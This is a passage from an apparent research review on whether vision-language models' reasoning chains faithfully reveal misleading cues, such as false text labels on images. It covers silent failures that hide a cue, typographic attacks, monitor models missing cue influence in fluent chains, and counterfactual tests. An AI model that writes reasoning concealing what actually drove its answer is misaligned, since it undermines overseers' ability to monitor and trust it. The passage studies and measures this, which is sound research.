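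The samples are all small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose their main comparison after the fact. When they corrected for all 24 comparisons across models and tasks, the interval for the 10-point rise in errors included zero. The second cue also made the misleading signal stronger, more redundant and easier to mention, all at once. They therefore call the result a counterexample to the idea that models resist a misleading cue more when they mention it more often. They don't claim that the result holds for all models or that mentioning the cue causes errors.

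They also looked for the cue's influence inside three of the models by copying each model's internal state, just before it answered, into a separate text prompt that contained neither the image nor the chain. States from marked scenes favoured the endorsed wrong option more than states from unmarked ones, by 8 to 49 points. In Qwen2.5-VL this happened in the 13 silent failures and the four acknowledged ones. The copied state may carry only a preference for an answer letter, so the test doesn't show that the model recognised the mark as a cue.

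### Asking for evidence first

Asking for evidence did not reliably reduce silent failures, which hide the cue, or targeted errors. Rahimiakbar and colleagues prompted models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Silent failures rose in five, stayed the same in three and fell in four.

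On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures fell from six to none, but it still made 39 errors. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%, and the number of reasoning chains that mentioned a cue fell from nine to two, even though the prompt asked the model to mention cues. When asked for evidence, the model seems to have described visual support for the wrong colour.

Cheng and colleagues' description prompts, by contrast, made older models more accurate on images with false words printed on them. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. A neutral description can include the apple's stem before the model has chosen an answer, while a request for evidence may produce a justification for "iPod" if the model is already leaning towards that answer. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and tasks. The evidence-first prompt combined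 two requests, so its results can't show which one was responsible for the effect.

A warning in the cue itself was no better at preventing errors. In another comparison, on 49 polygon scenes, the researchers attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator and said it might be wrong. Silent failures fell from 39 to 5, but targeted errors stayed at 43.

### Whether the reasons make a difference

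A model's written reasons may have no effect on its answer. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) tested how much a written reason can affect an answer by adding one to the picture. GPT-4V proposed a false label and a sentence defending it, and the researchers printed both in white space above and below the image. In one case, the label "Audi" came with the explanation that the car was "re-imagining an old design for a modern era". This explained away the car's old-fashioned look, which might otherwise have counted against the label.

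Across four models and five sets of pictures, mean accuracy was 52.9% without text and 36.4% with a randomly chosen false name. It fell to 25.9% with a false name chosen because it resembled the true one, and to 19.7% when GPT-4V supplied both the name and reasons for it. Because GPT-4V also chose different names, the last drop can't be attributed to the reasons alone.

A better comparison presented the false label alone, with a reason written for another image, or with a reason written for the same image. The matching reason misled every model the most. The mismatched reason had almost no effect on GPT-4V, but it misled the three weaker models more than the label alone did. A reason can thus make a false label more influential, though for GPT-4V, the most capable of these models, the reason had to fit the image. The models answered with only an option number, so the experiment doesn't show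 whether they would have repeated the given reason or invented their own when reasoning step by step.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by replacing the chains. They used 50 photographs with misleading cues and filled in the start of Qwen2.5-VL's response in different ways:

| Start of the response | Correct answers, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its own chain from the photograph with cues | 3 |
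| Its chain from the same photograph without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the photograph without cues | 38 |
| Its chain from the photograph without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer worked better than the full chain, and the chain without its answer barely helped, so the rise from 3 to 30 does not show that better reasoning corrected the model. The model accepted the suggested answer all 50 times, including when it was wrong, whereas the thinking models in Shi's prefilled-answer test rejected most wrong words.

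Reasons may still matter. After the researchers removed the answer, the chains contained mostly general remarks about how to approach the question. A specific observation, such as the apple's stem, might have had a larger effect. The sentences GPT-4V wrote for false labels were specific to each picture, which may be why they had an effect beyond that of the label.

### Cues that models leave out

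Balasubramanian and colleagues compared a wider range of cues, using 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Cues in the question included a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. Cues in the image included a text hint laid over the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left–right positions.

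Each question had two versions, one with a cue supporting the right answer and one with a cue supporting the wrong answer. The researchers examined chains from pairs where the model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, so the cue had probably influenced the answer. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each chain relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a chain faithful if it states that it relied on the cue. This is stricter than only requiring the chain to mention the cue, but it still depends on the chain's text and doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

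Models mentioned image cues, such as a hint in the picture, less often than text cues, such as a similar hint in the question. This suggests that a chain of thought is more likely to omit a false label in a photograph than a false caption in the prompt. Models also mentioned subtle cues less often than explicit ones, and they almost never mentioned box thickness or left–right position.

Thinking models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues far more often than instruct models or models that had learned to reason from worked solutions, and the cues changed their answers less. The other two groups almost never mentioned the cues, even when the cues strongly affected their answers. Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for the difference, because the models trained with it included closed ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which may differ in other ways. The researchers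 also had only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning.

Two further sets of photographs show that models don't leave a cue unmentioned simply because it is in the image. With Waterbirds, all the models often said they had used the background to identify the bird. With CelebA, a set of portraits in which blond hair is more common among the women, none said they had used gender to decide whether a person was blond, though many mentioned gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Relying on a label usually seems reasonable, so a model might readily cite the note on the apple, perhaps most readily when it has accepted the note as true.

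Even frequent mentions may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave reasoning chains from instruct and thinking models to a monitor model. In one test, they told the monitor that a hint might be present and asked whether it had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they gave no warning and asked whether the monitored model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

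When warned, the monitor often succeeded on chains from thinking models because these models tend to mention the hint. Without the warning, it often mistook their long, fluent chains for real visual reasoning. Instruct models mentioned the hint less, but the unwarned monitor did better on their shorter chains, which often visibly conflicted with the image. In a smaller check without the warning, GPT-5.4-mini scored similarly, so the difficulty probably isn't just due to a weak monitor. People reviewing thousands of chains won't know in advance which photographs contain a false label.

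### Removing an object to see whether it mattered

Instead of adding a cue, researchers can remove something and check whether the explanation had mentioned it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, with over 5,000 pairs of photographs that differ by one object. None of them involves misleading text. For each pair, the test measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move:

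$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_k^{\text{original}} - p_k^{\text{edited}}\right|$$

The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A high score means the model tends to mention objects that affect its answer and leave out those that don't.

All eight open models scored low. The average correlation was 0.20 on questions about everyday knowledge and 0.13 on judging whether a statement fits a picture. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the averages rose to 0.30 and 0.26. Surprisingly, explanations written after the answer tracked the evidence better than reasoning written before it. A model that has already answered may pick out the objects that support its answer, while one that reasons first may list everything in view.

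Noise may also explain part of the difference. In a control with one model, an image editor reproduced each picture without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, this alone produced a shift 57% as large as the average shift from removing an object, compared with 36% when it answered first. Shifts unrelated to the object lower the correlation, so the scores may somewhat understate how well reasoning chains track the evidence.

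A simpler score counts a failure only if the top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. Scores with a chain were between 0.86 and 0.94, but this score is high whenever the top answer rarely changes. In the control experiment, removing an object changed the model's top answer in 13.8% of cases with a chain, so the model would have scored about 0.86 even if it had never mentioned the removed object.

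For the labelled apple, the object to remove is the note. SCAM already contains pairs of photographs with and without a note, but the models it tested gave only an option letter. If models wrote reasoning chains for both versions, the same correlation would show whether the chains mention the note when it changes the answer. This still wouldn't establish causal faithfulness, because a chain can mention an influential note without explaining how it affected the answer.

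### Checking one observation at a time

A silent failure such as the chain about rounded edges contains false observations, which someone with the photograph can check. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had a vision-language model do this. It first described the image, then divided the chain into observations and inferences and checked each observation against the picture. The result is

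$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{false observations}}{\text{all observations}}$$

Some answers were right despite false observations or wrong despite accurate ones, so the rate measures something accuracy doesn't. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of four judges, agreed closely with people on which sentences were observations (correlation of 0.93) but less closely on whether the observations were true (0.69).

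Uppaal and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet find the first false observation in a thinking model's reasoning, then had the thinking model try again from that point. On MMVP, the rate of false observations for ThinkLite-VL-7B fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so reducing false observations doesn't guarantee better answers. The drop to 1.7% may also be overstated, because two closely related Claude models found the errors and scored the result.

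The tests contained no false labels, and the method would miss some of the failures that labels cause. "A note on the object reads 'iPod'" is a true observation, so a chain that moves from it to the wrong answer can still have a rate of zero. The judge is also a vision-language model and might accept the label when describing the image. Masking the note in the judge's copy of the photograph would reduce that risk, but the judge could no longer confirm that the note was there.

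### Answers that contradict the chain

Sometimes the reasoning chain describes the object correctly and the answer is still wrong. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Call an Apple Red*, using partly coloured line drawings in which the misleading influence was general knowledge, not text. Models had to state how much of an object must be coloured before they would call it that colour, and to name the object's colour. GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own threshold in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a typical colour. For one apple, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the drawing was "predominantly white", and still answered "red".

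People also named the colour at much lower coverage than their stated rules required, switching at about 26% to 33% although their average thresholds were 52% to 60%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas. That explanation doesn't apply to the models, which estimated the coverage accurately. The image also influenced the rules the models were supposed to follow. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones.

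Balasubramanian and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in tests with misleading cues. In one chain, the model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The cue suggested this answer, but the model didn't mention the cue. Such contradictions were more common when the cue contradicted the correct answer. Like the inconsistent chains that Zhao and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, they show that the written reasoning didn't determine the answer, but they don't show what did.

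A reader can therefore treat a contradiction as a sign of a cue that the chain never mentions. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found fewer of these contradictions with image cues than with text cues. Models are also less likely to mention image cues, so a reader is more likely to miss their influence.
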